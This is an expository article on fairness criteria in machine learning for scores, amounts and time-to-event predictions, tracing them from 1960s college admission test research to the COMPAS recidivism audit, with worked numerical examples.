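# Fairness in Machine Learning Beyond Classification: Scores, Amounts and Times to an Event

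## Yes-or-no predictions, scores, amounts and times

Researchers on fairness in machine learning study programs that learn from past records to make predictions about people. They mainly ask whether those predictions treat groups equitably, such as men and women, or Black and white loan applicants. The characteristic that defines the groups is called the *protected attribute*. Banks, employers, courts, hospitals and welfare agencies all act on these predictions. Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fair treatment.

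Most of those definitions assume a yes-or-no question, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will turn up in court. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, attribute this partly to convenience, because it is easy to compare the fractions of each group that a system accepts. *Fairmetrics* (2025) presents a software package for measuring fairness that still handles only yes-or-no predictions, and describes this as standard practice. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, found little work on predicting when something will happen.

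The decisions themselves often have more than two options. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a judge can detain or free a defendant, but can also set bail or order supervised release, and that a loan officer decides the terms of a loan as well as whether to grant it. Research tends to reduce both decisions to a choice between two actions.

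### Four kinds of output

The simplest prediction is a *category*, and predicting one is called *classification*. A court may act on a prediction of whether a defendant will commit a crime before trial. A *score* is a number that ranks people by predicted risk or merit. Doctors use one such score, the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, to decide which patients should see a kidney specialist first. An *amount* is a quantity such as a cost, a grade or a price, and predicting one is called *regression*. A bank does this when it works out how much to lend on a credit card. A model can also predict the *time to an event*. A hospital may plan a patient's treatment around the predicted time until the disease returns.

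Scores, amounts and times can easily be turned into categories. Somebody picks a *threshold*, and every score above it counts as a "yes". Most classifiers already compute a score first and then apply a threshold. This loses information, because a borrower just above the threshold and one far above it get the same answer. For times, the equivalent of a threshold is a horizon, as in "will this patient die within three years?" In *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis*, Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022) accept using a horizon only where it coincides with when somebody has to decide, and they think it generally does not.

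A predicted category is either right or wrong, but a predicted amount can be too high or too low, by a little or a lot. The difference between the predicted and true values for one person is called the *residual*. Authors differ on which value they subtract from the other, so readers need to know the convention to tell whether a positive residual means the prediction was too high or too low.

### Three criteria, counted

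Write A for a person's group, Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the prediction. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", so that knowing the one tells you nothing about the other, and a vertical bar means "among people who share the same value of". Most definitions that compare groups are then versions of one of three conditions:

- *Demographic parity*, also called *independence*: Ŷ ⊥ A. Predictions have the same distribution in every group.
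- *Separation*: Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Among people with the same true outcome, predictions have the same distribution in every group.
- *Sufficiency*: Y ⊥ A | Ŷ. Among people with the same prediction, true outcomes have the same distribution in every group.

For a yes-or-no prediction, all three can be expressed as rates calculated from simple counts. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict who will default in two groups of 100 borrowers each. In the first group 50 people will default and in the second 20 will, so the groups' *base rates*, the shares who will default, are 50% and 20%. In both groups the model correctly flags 80% of the people who will default and mistakenly flags 20% of those who will repay. That makes 40 correct and 10 mistaken flags in the first group, and 16 of each in the second.

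Demographic parity requires equal *selection rates*, meaning that the same share of each group gets the positive prediction, which here is the unwelcome one. The rates are 50% and 32%, so the model fails. Separation requires equal error rates. The *false positive rate* is the share of repayers whom the model flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of defaulters whom it misses. Both are 20% in each group, so the model passes. Sufficiency requires equal *predictive values*. Among flagged people, 80% default in the first group and only 50% in the second. Among unflagged people, 80% repay in the first group and 94% in the second, so the model fails sufficiency on both measures.

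Whether this lender is fair depends on whose viewpoint one takes. A borrower who would repay has a one-in-five chance of being wrongly flagged, whichever group she belongs to. The loan officer sees only the flag, which is right four times in five for one group but only half the time for the other. Mitchell and colleagues link separation to the viewpoint of the people the model evaluates and sufficiency to that of the decision-maker. Both criteria take the recorded outcomes as given. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out that a perfect predictor always satisfies both, so if past injustice shaped those outcomes, enforcing either criterion may perpetuate that injustice.

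When outcomes differ between groups, as they do for this lender, separation and sufficiency can both hold only if prediction is perfect. Mitchell and colleagues collect several closely related proofs. Demographic parity and sufficiency cannot both hold when outcomes differ, even with perfect prediction, because a perfect predictor reproduces the difference. When the outcome is yes-or-no and base rates differ, demographic parity and separation can both hold only if the predictions are unrelated to the outcome.

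That last result depends on having only two outcomes. Suppose loans can end well, badly or somewhere in between, and a score is high for every good loan, low for every bad one and equally likely to be high or low for the rest. One group's loans are 25% good, 50% in between and 25% bad, while the other's are 40%, 20% and 40%. Half of each group then scores high, and people with the same outcome have the same chance of a high score in both groups, so demographic parity and separation both hold even though the groups have different mixes of outcomes. The example is contrived, but it is a reason to check theorems about yes-or-no outcomes before applying them to amounts and times.

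### The same criteria for amounts

When the prediction is an amount, the three conditions keep their wording but compare whole distributions. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) states them this way for predictions that support surgeons' decisions. For an insurer that predicts each customer's yearly claims, demographic parity means that the predictions have the same distribution in each group, so the same share of each group lies above any given threshold. Separation means that among customers whose actual claims total $3,000, the predictions have the same distribution in each group. Sufficiency means that among customers predicted to claim $3,000, the actual claims have the same distribution in each group.

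Sufficiency is harder to check for amounts than for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 customers and predicts each one's costs to the cent. Testing sufficiency at $3,000.00 would mean comparing the two groups' true costs among customers with exactly that prediction, and there may be only one such customer, or none. Yes-or-no predictions avoid this problem because two possible predictions and two possible outcomes sort each group into four cells, usually with plenty of people in each. Steinberg and colleagues explain that, for amounts, the fractions used in the yes-or-no case become *densities*, which measure how thickly people are concentrated around a value, even if nobody has exactly that value. An analyst has to estimate a density, either by assuming a shape for it, such as a bell curve, or by pooling people with nearby values. The verdict on fairness then depends partly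 on the assumed shape, or on how close values must be to be pooled.

Comparing groups by their average prediction loses no information when predictions are yes or no, since the average of ones and zeros is the share of ones. When predictions are amounts, the averages can hide important differences. Suppose every customer truly costs an insurer $1,000. The insurer predicts $1,000 for everyone in the first group, but in the second it predicts $500 for half and $1,500 for the other half. The averages are equal, but if premiums follow predictions, half of the second group pays 50% too much. Steinberg and colleagues object to earlier measures built on averages for this reason, since they can miss harmful differences in spread.

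Their own solution uses classifiers instead of densities. It trains one classifier to infer each person's group from the true outcome alone, and another to infer it from the true outcome and the prediction together. If the second performs better, the predictions carry information about group membership that the outcomes do not account for, and separation fails. The test for sufficiency is the same, except that the first classifier uses the prediction alone. Apart from estimation error, each measure ranges from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (maximally unfair). In a simulation with 1,000 people, the separation measure was roughly 0 when the predictions treated the two groups alike and 0.32 when the groups' predictions differed in variance, a difference that comparing averages would miss.

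The method's weak point is its helper classifiers. When they fail to guess the group, the predictions may be fair or the classifiers may be poor, and Steinberg and colleagues concede that it is difficult to tell which. *Comparative Separation* (2026) also warns that the extra models can introduce errors into the measurement. Still, the method covers sufficiency beyond binary scenarios, so *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* goes too far in stating that the literature treats sufficiency only in binary ones. Sonabend and colleagues err in the other direction when they write that classification metrics may extend directly to regression, since the definitions still apply but the metrics can no longer be computed by counting.

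A related requirement, *calibration within groups*, is easier to check than sufficiency and often confused with it. When scores are probabilities, calibration within groups means that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome in each group, and likewise for every other score. For yes-or-no outcomes, this guarantees sufficiency, because the percentage of people who have the outcome fully describes its distribution. For amounts, it guarantees only that people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in each group. Customers with a prediction of $3,000 may cost $3,000 on average in both groups, even if their actual costs are all close to $3,000 in one group and range from $0 to $50,000 in the other.

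### Times that nobody has fully observed

*Survival analysis* is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. The name comes from early work on death, but Chen (2024) stresses in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* that the event can just as well be a new offence or the end of a subscription. Ordinary regression learns from people whose true outcomes are on record, but in survival data many of the true times are only partly known. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) list the usual reasons in *Survival Analysis Part I*: the study closes before the event has happened, the researchers lose touch with the person, or some other event makes further observation impossible. In each case, the record gives only a lower limit on the time, which is called *right censoring*.

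In an invented example, a clinic follows five patients for up to twelve months after cancer treatment, watching for relapses. At the start, a model gives each patient a risk score from 1 to 10.

| Patient | Months observed | Why observation ended | Risk score | Known to have relapsed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | relapse | 7 | Ben, Carla, Dev, Eva |
| Ben | 4 | moved away (censored) | 9 | nobody |
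| Carla | 6 | relapse | 4 | Dev, Eva |
| Dev | 9 | relapse | 5 | Eva |
| Eva | 12 | study closed (censored) | 2 | nobody |

The *survival function*, S(t) = P(T > t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t, where T is the true time of the event. Suppose the clinic wants S(9), the chance of getting past month 9 without a relapse. If it drops the two censored patients, Ben and Eva, the other three all relapsed by then, so the estimate is 0. If it counts Ben and Eva as free of relapse, the estimate is 40%. Wang and colleagues warn that both shortcuts lead to significant bias. The standard remedy, the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, includes each patient for as long as the clinic observes them. In month 2, four of the five patients avoid a relapse. Ben then leaves the calculation. Two of the remaining three patients avoid a relapse in month 6, and one of the remaining two does in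 month 9. Multiplying 4/5 by 2/3 by 1/2 gives about 27%.

The multiplication is valid only if a patient's leaving is unrelated to what would have happened to them next. That condition holds if Ben moved for a new job. But if he moved in with relatives because he was getting weaker, he was probably closer to a relapse than the patients who stayed, and 27% is too optimistic. This is called *informative censoring*. Clark and colleagues say that standard methods are not valid when it occurs, but that the bias is likely to be small if few people drop out.

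The corresponding fractions who relapsed are one in five in month 2, one in three in month 6 and one in two in month 9. These are crude versions of the *hazard*, the rate at which the event happens at a given moment among those who have not yet had it. In continuous time the hazard is h(t) = −d/dt log S(t), so the hazard at every moment determines the survival function, and vice versa.

The hazard is the basis of the *Cox model*, which *Survival Analysis Part II*, from the same series of articles as Clark and colleagues' introduction, describes as the most common way of relating survival times to several characteristics at once in medical research. Its equation is

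h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ).

Here h₀(t) is a *baseline hazard* that is the same for everyone and can vary over time in any pattern. The x's are a person's characteristics, such as age or tumour size, and the b's are weights estimated from the data. If smoking has a weight of 0.7, then a smoker's hazard is always exp(0.7), or about 2, times that of an otherwise identical non-smoker. Doubling the hazard squares the chance of survival, so if 80% of the non-smokers survive the first year, about 64% of the smokers do (0.8 squared).

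The weighted sum in the brackets is a risk score, and it ranks people in the same order at every point in time. This is convenient, but the model does not fit a patient whose risk is high just after an operation and low afterwards. Chen remarks that the assumption of proportional hazards often fails in practice. Newer models drop this assumption and predict a separate survival curve for each person.

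Sonabend and colleagues observe that fairness criteria therefore face two obstacles: the prediction may be a whole curve rather than a single number, and censoring leaves some true outcomes unknown. An auditor can still check demographic parity, which compares only predictions, without knowing when anyone relapsed. Separation and sufficiency also require the true outcome, which is unknown for Ben and Eva.

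The order of events is often known even when some times are censored. The *concordance index* uses this order. It estimates the probability that, of two people, the one who has the event sooner was given the higher risk. A pair is comparable, meaning its order is certain, if the patient with the shorter observed time had the event. Five patients form ten pairs, and the last column of the table lists the seven that are comparable. Ada and Ben are comparable even though Ben is censored, because he was still well when she relapsed. Ben and Carla are not comparable, because he left in month 4, two months before her relapse, and could have relapsed in month 5 or never. The same uncertainty rules out Ben's pairs with Dev and Eva.

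The model orders five of the seven pairs correctly. It misorders Ada and Ben, since Ben has the higher score, and also Carla and Dev. The concordance index is 5/7, or about 0.71, where 1 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

Wang and colleagues call the index robust to censoring. Chen is more guarded, and the table shows why. Three of the four pairs that include Ben dropped out because of when he moved away. Comparable pairs are a skewed sample of all pairs, which becomes a fairness problem if one group drops out of observation earlier than another. The index also measures only order. Halving everyone's predicted chance of relapse would leave it at 0.71, even if the clinic then badly underestimated the danger. And when the aim is to predict the risk of death within a fixed period, such as ten years, a wrong model can score higher than the correct one. Chen advises using several measures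 together.

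## College admission tests and the later turn to classification

The earliest mathematical definitions of fair prediction concerned an amount, the grade average that an applicant would earn at college. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred federally funded universities and larger employers from discriminating by race, and people soon asked whether admission and hiring tests broke the new law. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) single out the years 1966 to 1976, when researchers wrote down many of the definitions that computer scientists proposed again some forty years later.

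### One line for all students

The best known of these definitions comes from T. Anne Cleary, who worked at Educational Testing Service, which developed the SAT admission test. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) looked at how colleges turn a test score into a predicted grade average. A journal version followed in 1968.

Write X for a student's test score and Y for the grade average the student later earns. The college fits a single straight line to the records of all its past students:

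Ŷ = a + bX.

Take the residual as the actual grade minus the predicted one, Y − Ŷ, so that a positive residual means the prediction was too low. The test is unbiased if the residuals average zero at every score x in every group g:

E[Y − (a + bX) | X = x, A = g] = 0,

where E stands for the average. Put another way, if the college fitted a separate line for each group, all the lines would coincide.

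Suppose the common line is Ŷ = 0.4 + 0.002X, which predicts a grade average of 2.8 for anyone who scores 1,200.

- In the first group, students with 1,200 average 2.9. Their mean residual is +0.1, so the line underpredicts.
- In the second group, students with 1,200 average 2.6. Their mean residual is −0.2, so the line overpredicts.

If similar gaps appear at other scores, the test is biased by this definition. Cleary thought "unfair" fitted best when the prediction was too low, as it is for the first group here, because those students lose places to people who will do worse.

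Cleary's rule is in effect calibration within groups, which is weaker than sufficiency when the outcome is an amount. Hutchinson and Mitchell treat Cleary's rule and sufficiency as equivalent when scores and grades follow a joint normal distribution, but the equivalence also requires grades to be equally spread around the regression line in each group.

Cleary tested the SAT for bias at three racially integrated colleges. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that information on race was patchy, so she pieced it together from an admissions office, a list kept by the civil rights organisation NAACP and class photographs. At the two eastern colleges, the regression lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, the line fitted to both groups together overpredicted Black students' grades, so the test was slightly biased in their favour.

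Larger studies later found the same overprediction. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may instead be biased against Black students, but less so than college grades are. The rule cannot exclude this possibility because it relies on grades being unbiased. If professors grade one group unfairly low, even a perfectly accurate test of ability will appear biased in that group's favor.

Mbekeani and Koretz (2024), in *Differential prediction for disadvantaged students and schools*, raise a different doubt about what the residuals measure. They followed students who left New York City's public high schools in 2011 and enrolled at the City University of New York. After accounting for the characteristics of the high schools, they found no difference in prediction errors by race or ethnicity among students from the same school. Overprediction was associated with a higher share of Black and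 Hispanic students at the school, whatever the student's own race. The study covers only one city and one university system, but if the pattern is general, a college that adjusted its predictions by race would lower its prediction for a Black student even when graduates of that student's school do as well as their scores predict.

### Rival rules and the pass mark

Even a line that fits both groups perfectly can shut most of one group out. In 1971 Robert Thorndike argued that fairness depends on how a college uses a test, and proposed that it admit each group in proportion to the share who could succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would reach a satisfactory grade, their admission rates should stand in the ratio 50 to 80. Writing y* for the satisfactory grade and x_g for the score that group g needs for admission, the rule is that

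P(X > x_g | A = g) / P(Y > y* | A = g)

must be the same in every group.

In the early 1970s, Nancy Cole, a researcher at the American College Testing Program, offered a refinement in *Bias in Selection*. She asked that applicants who would succeed have the same chance of admission whatever their group, so that P(X > x_g | Y > y*, A = g) is equal across groups. Richard Darlington's proposal was more openly political. He proposed that a college first decide how many grade points, k, it would give up to admit a minority student, and then select on predicted grades with that bonus included. Setting k to zero leaves selection on predicted grades alone.

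Cole calculated the results of applying each rule to the same applicants. In one of her cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. A single line predicts grades equally well for both groups, but the minority group scores lower on average, and 31% of its applicants would reach the pass mark, compared with 50% of majority applicants. The cutoffs below are in standard deviations from the majority's average score.

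| Rule | Minority cutoff | Majority cutoff | Minority admitted | Majority admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted grades (Cleary) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Proportional to success (Thorndike) | 0.11 | 0.78 | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chances for those who would succeed (Cole) | −0.02 | 0.81 | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Bonus of half a grade unit (Darlington) | −0.16 | 0.84 | 20% | 20% |

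Under the first rule, a minority applicant who would succeed has about a one-in-ten chance of admission, while a similar majority applicant has more than a one-in-three chance. Cole's rule removes that difference. On these assumptions, it only slightly reduces the number of admitted students who would succeed, from about 76 in 100 to about 75.

The rules diverge further when the test predicts poorly for one group. Predictions for that group then cluster around its average, and if the average is low, almost nobody reaches the cutoff. In another of Cole's cases, selection on predicted grades admits no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them could succeed. Her rule requires the college to compensate for its poor predictor by admitting more of the group. She argued that applicants should not be disadvantaged by the institution's failure to find a better test.

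Darlington showed why no test could satisfy everyone. He restated the definitions as correlations, which measure on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two quantities move together. Let ρ(A,X) be the correlation between group and test score, ρ(A,Y) that between group and grades, and ρ(X,Y) that between score and grades. Suppose ρ(A,Y) is 0.2 and ρ(X,Y) is 0.5. The competing definitions then permit very different correlations between group and score:

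- Cleary's rule: ρ(A,X) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(X,Y) = 0.4.
- Thorndike's rule: ρ(A,X) = ρ(A,Y) = 0.2.
- No remaining link between group and score once grades are taken into account, a relative of separation: ρ(A,X) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(X,Y) = 0.1.
- No link between group and score at all, a relative of demographic parity: ρ(A,X) = 0.

The first three agree only if the test predicts grades perfectly or grades do not differ by group. The formula for Cleary's rule also has the awkward consequence that the worse a test predicts grades, the more its scores may differ between groups and still count as fair. If ρ(X,Y) drops to 0.25, the permitted correlation doubles to 0.8. Hutchinson and Mitchell caution that these formulas match the original definitions exactly only for bell-shaped distributions.

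In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered two more criteria. The first, which is separation for a yes-or-no outcome, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would succeed and equal rejection rates among those who would fail. The second, sufficiency, requires equal success rates across groups among the admitted and equal failure rates among the rejected. They endorsed neither. Their main argument was that such parity rules can legitimize the discrimination they are supposed to remedy. They also believed that equal error rates require equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this is mistaken, and the lender in the earlier example had equal error rates with unequal base rates. Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to assign a value to each possible result, including the value of reducing disadvantage, and choose the policy with the highest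 expected total.

Several of these definitions had already reduced the continuous outcome to pass or fail. Cleary's rule and Darlington's correlations use the whole range of grades, but the definitions of Thorndike, Cole, and Petersen and Novick require a pass mark, so they count a student who barely passes the same as the best in the year. Cole acknowledged that colleges often care about degrees of success, but defended the pass mark for institutions that give the same diploma to everyone who reaches the minimum.

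Research on such definitions nearly stopped after 1976. In 2001, Cole called its results "ultimately disappointing" because nobody had found an agreed way to tell whether a test was fair. Despite this lack of agreement, from 1981 the US Employment Service ranked job applicants only against others of their own ethnic group. Critics called this method race-norming, and Congress banned it in 1991. Race-norming gives every group the same distribution of scores, so it enforces demographic parity on a score without any threshold.

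### Research after 2016

Research on fairness in machine learning grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s. The number of papers per year cited in Caton and Haas's survey, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), rises clearly from 2016 and 2017. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. In the same year, Cole's rule reappeared in computer science under the name "equality of opportunity".

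Hutchinson and Mitchell found that regression played a much larger part in research on tests than it does in research on fairness in machine learning, where correlation as a measure of fairness is "all but absent". Caton and Haas likewise observe that much of the early work on tests dealt with continuous outcomes and correlations, while much of the machine learning literature emphasises binary classification. The layout of their survey reflects this emphasis. The main methods for binary outcomes fill one part, while regression shares another with recommender systems, language processing and the search for patterns in unlabelled data.

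The limits of the *Fairmetrics* package and the gap that Wang and colleagues found suggest that the imbalance lasted into 2025 and 2026. These observations come from people who work in the field, and none measures how large the imbalance is.

### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Critics object first that whether a test or model is fair can depend on a threshold that nobody has set. Cleary, for example, was a test designer, and Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the designer of an admission test may not know which students will take it or how many places each college has. They add that developers sometimes make a model fair at a default threshold, such as a probability of 0.5, although another threshold can change the result a great deal.

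With a common cutoff of 0.71 for Cole's two groups of applicants, the college admits 4.5% of the minority group and 23.9% of the majority, a gap of 19 percentage points and a ratio of about one to five. A college with more room might set the cutoff at −1. It would then admit 50% and 84%, a gap of 34 points and a ratio of about three to five. The disparity grows when measured by the gap and shrinks when measured by the ratio, even though the test and the applicants are the same.

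Often there is no threshold because the decision is about an amount, as with the terms of a loan or the size of a scholarship. Suppose a college uses predicted grades to set scholarship amounts, and half of each group receives a scholarship. Auditing only whether students receive one would show demographic parity, even if the awards average $10,000 in one group and $2,000 in the other.

A binary label also does not record when an event happened. Two students who fail to graduate within four years get the same label, even if one left in the first month and the other in the last term. If most dropouts in one group leave early and most in another leave late, the two groups can have the same dropout rate but need help at different times.

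Some of these losses are easy to repair. An auditor who is unsure of the threshold can test many thresholds, and equal selection rates at every threshold amount to demographic parity for the score. But if the records contain only a yes or a no, the auditor cannot recover the size of an award or the date of an event by changing the threshold.

### Calibrated scores and thresholds set by cost

Many decisions, however, have just two options, such as whether to give a patient a screening test. For such cases, a group of statisticians and legal scholars argue that a sound rule already exists and that adding fairness constraints makes it worse. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Designing equitable algorithms*, using diabetes as an example and drawing on a more technical paper by Corbett-Davies and co-authors.

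The rule starts from a person's true chance of having the condition, p. Let B be the benefit of acting when the person has it, and C the cost of acting when the person does not. Acting is worthwhile on average if pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which means that

p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Doctors can apply it to a risk score if the score is calibrated, because a score of 2% then means a 2% risk. If the score is calibrated in every group, and costs and benefits are the same for everyone, the best threshold is also the same in every group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use a threshold of 1.5% for diabetes, above which patients typically gain from screening. Under the formula, this threshold means that catching one case is worth about 66 unnecessary tests.

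They estimated risk from a national health survey of 18,000 American adults. With a model that included race and ethnicity, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients had an estimated risk above 1.5%, so the common threshold violates demographic parity. To achieve parity while screening the same overall share of patients, doctors would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then undergo tests whose burdens outweigh the benefits, and some Asian patients would miss tests that would help them.

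Equalising error rates does similar damage. Under the common threshold, the false negative rate is 1.7% for white patients and below 0.1% for Asian patients. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7%, but again by testing some people who should not be tested and not testing others who should be. An error rate describes everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it. A larger share of white patients have low risks, so the groups' error rates differ even when doctors treat people with the same risk identically.

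Leaving race out of the model did not help either. The model then estimated a 1.15% risk of diabetes for some Asian patients, when about 2% of similar patients had the disease. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a beneficial screening, and about 9% of white patients would have had an unnecessary one. Cleary had raised the same objection to predicting grades with a single regression line for all groups when that line underpredicts one group.

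In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022), Pfohl, Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke caused by clogged arteries, which doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. They trained some models in the standard way and others with fairness methods, which either penalized unequal error rates or unequal accuracy between groups, or aimed to improve results for the worst-served group. They compared the models by *net benefit*, the share of patients correctly treated minus the share treated unnecessarily, with the second share weighted according to the risk threshold for treatment. The fairness methods typically gave no group a greater net benefit than standard training followed by a well-chosen threshold.

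That is a strong argument against imposing equal error rates on a screening programme, but it depends on assumptions that Pfohl and colleagues state openly. They assume that the records measure illness equally well in every group, and that no shortage of money or staff limits how many patients doctors can treat. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use the example of free rides to court to show what happens under a shortage. In Boston, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. A programme that maximises court appearances would therefore spend more of its budget on white defendants. Whether it should is a question about values that the threshold formula does not settle.

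Cole's objection also still applies. A model may have no useful information about one group except that 16% of its members would succeed, and so give each of them a score of 16%. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 50% excludes every member of the group who would have succeeded. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a common threshold can give a misleading impression of fairness when a model misses differences between people. Calibration therefore needs to be combined with accurate prediction in each group, as they recommend.

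The defence and the critique both keep the score, and neither judges a model by its error rates at one arbitrary threshold. They differ once outcomes vary in size or timing. The formula above uses a single B for every true case, so a heart attack next year and one in nine years count the same. A rule that only determines whether to act also cannot determine how much money a college should award.

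### Does any statistical property settle the matter?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, has come to doubt the whole idea of algorithmic fairness. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the statistical properties of an algorithm have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He argues that fairness is a property of the entire decision-making system, which includes the institution, its staff and the people it judges, so it is a category error to ask whether the algorithm alone is fair.

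His first argument is that a system can treat groups equally and still treat them all badly. If ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, often on the basis of a score that defendants could barely understand or challenge. Similarly, vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers check whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool found that it gave a candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could satisfy demographic parity and still humiliate everyone who has to use it. Employers mostly use these tools for low-paid jobs, a pattern that an audit of a single tool cannot reveal.

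He also criticizes how researchers handle thresholds. Many compare policies without asking where the threshold should be, or assume a fixed budget so that the question never arises. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson addressed it by asking survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents thought even short stays in jail so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose that risk. Applied to these findings, the cost-based rule implies that courts should not detain people based on these scores at all.

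Narayanan still sees some value in statistical audits. He regards unequal error rates as a useful warning sign, and he credits public pressure over discrimination with changes such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener. He claims that such successes are rare, but he bases this on a survey of well-known cases, not a systematic count. In diabetes screening, the link between score and outcome seems fairly direct, provided that doctors follow the recommendation.

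Kentucky's courts show why that proviso matters. When the state introduced a risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan cites, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions in response to the scores more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. An auditor who examined only the scores would have missed this difference, whether the scores were categories, amounts or predicted times.

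## COMPAS: a ten-point score audited as a yes-or-no prediction

Most defendants who enter jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a questionnaire, and a program called COMPAS uses their answers to score their risk of reoffending as a whole number from 1 to 10. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. An auditor can treat such a score as a yes-or-no prediction, as a ranking, or as a forecast of how soon somebody will reoffend. Researchers have audited the scores of the same defendants in all three ways and reached different conclusions.

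ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses scores obtained through a public records request for everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters kept the 11,757 people who were scored before trial and matched them with criminal records up to 1 April 2016. They counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking, so the results concern arrests and omit crimes that the police never discovered.

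### The cut at "medium"

For its best-known result, ProPublica treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend within two years. It took both the cutoff and the two-year period from Northpointe's own guide for practitioners, which states that the score is meant to cover two years and that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. ProPublica's table covers 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

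| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share who reoffended, among medium or high scores | 63% | 59% |
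| Share who did not reoffend, among low scores | 65% | 71% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. The score therefore fails separation at this cutoff, and the differences in both error rates favour white defendants.

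Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion that COMPAS is racially biased and based its defence on the predictive values. A medium or high score was followed by a new arrest about equally often for both groups (63% and 59% of the time), which is close to what sufficiency requires. Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence" of applying unbiased rules to groups whose scores are distributed differently. It also considered these rates useless to practitioners, who cannot know in advance which defendants will reoffend.

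The first part of this defence is mathematically correct. In ProPublica's table, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency when base rates differ. The mathematics does not settle whether a practitioner's needs should decide the matter. ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

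Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as positive predictions, because this inflates the false positive rate. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* called the disparity at this stricter cutoff "starker". That is true of the ratio between the two rates, which grew from about two to about three, but not of the difference, which shrank from 21 percentage points to 11.

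Another of ProPublica's rejoinders misread the *likelihood ratio*, the share of reoffenders who score medium or high divided by the share of non-reoffenders who do. The ratio is 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a medium or high score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with such scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The likelihood ratio is the number by which a medium or high score multiplies a group's starting odds of reoffending. White defendants start at 966 reoffenders to 1,488 non-reoffenders, or odds of 0.65, and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45. Black defendants start at 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70. A medium or high score is therefore stronger evidence of reoffending for a white defendant, but a Black defendant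 with such a score is still slightly more likely to be re-arrested.

ProPublica's remaining argument was a regression that adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. After these adjustments, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to score medium or high. This difference is harder to dismiss as an effect of base rates. But the regression used only a few facts about each person, while the COMPAS survey has more than 130 questions, so the difference could come from answers ProPublica did not have.

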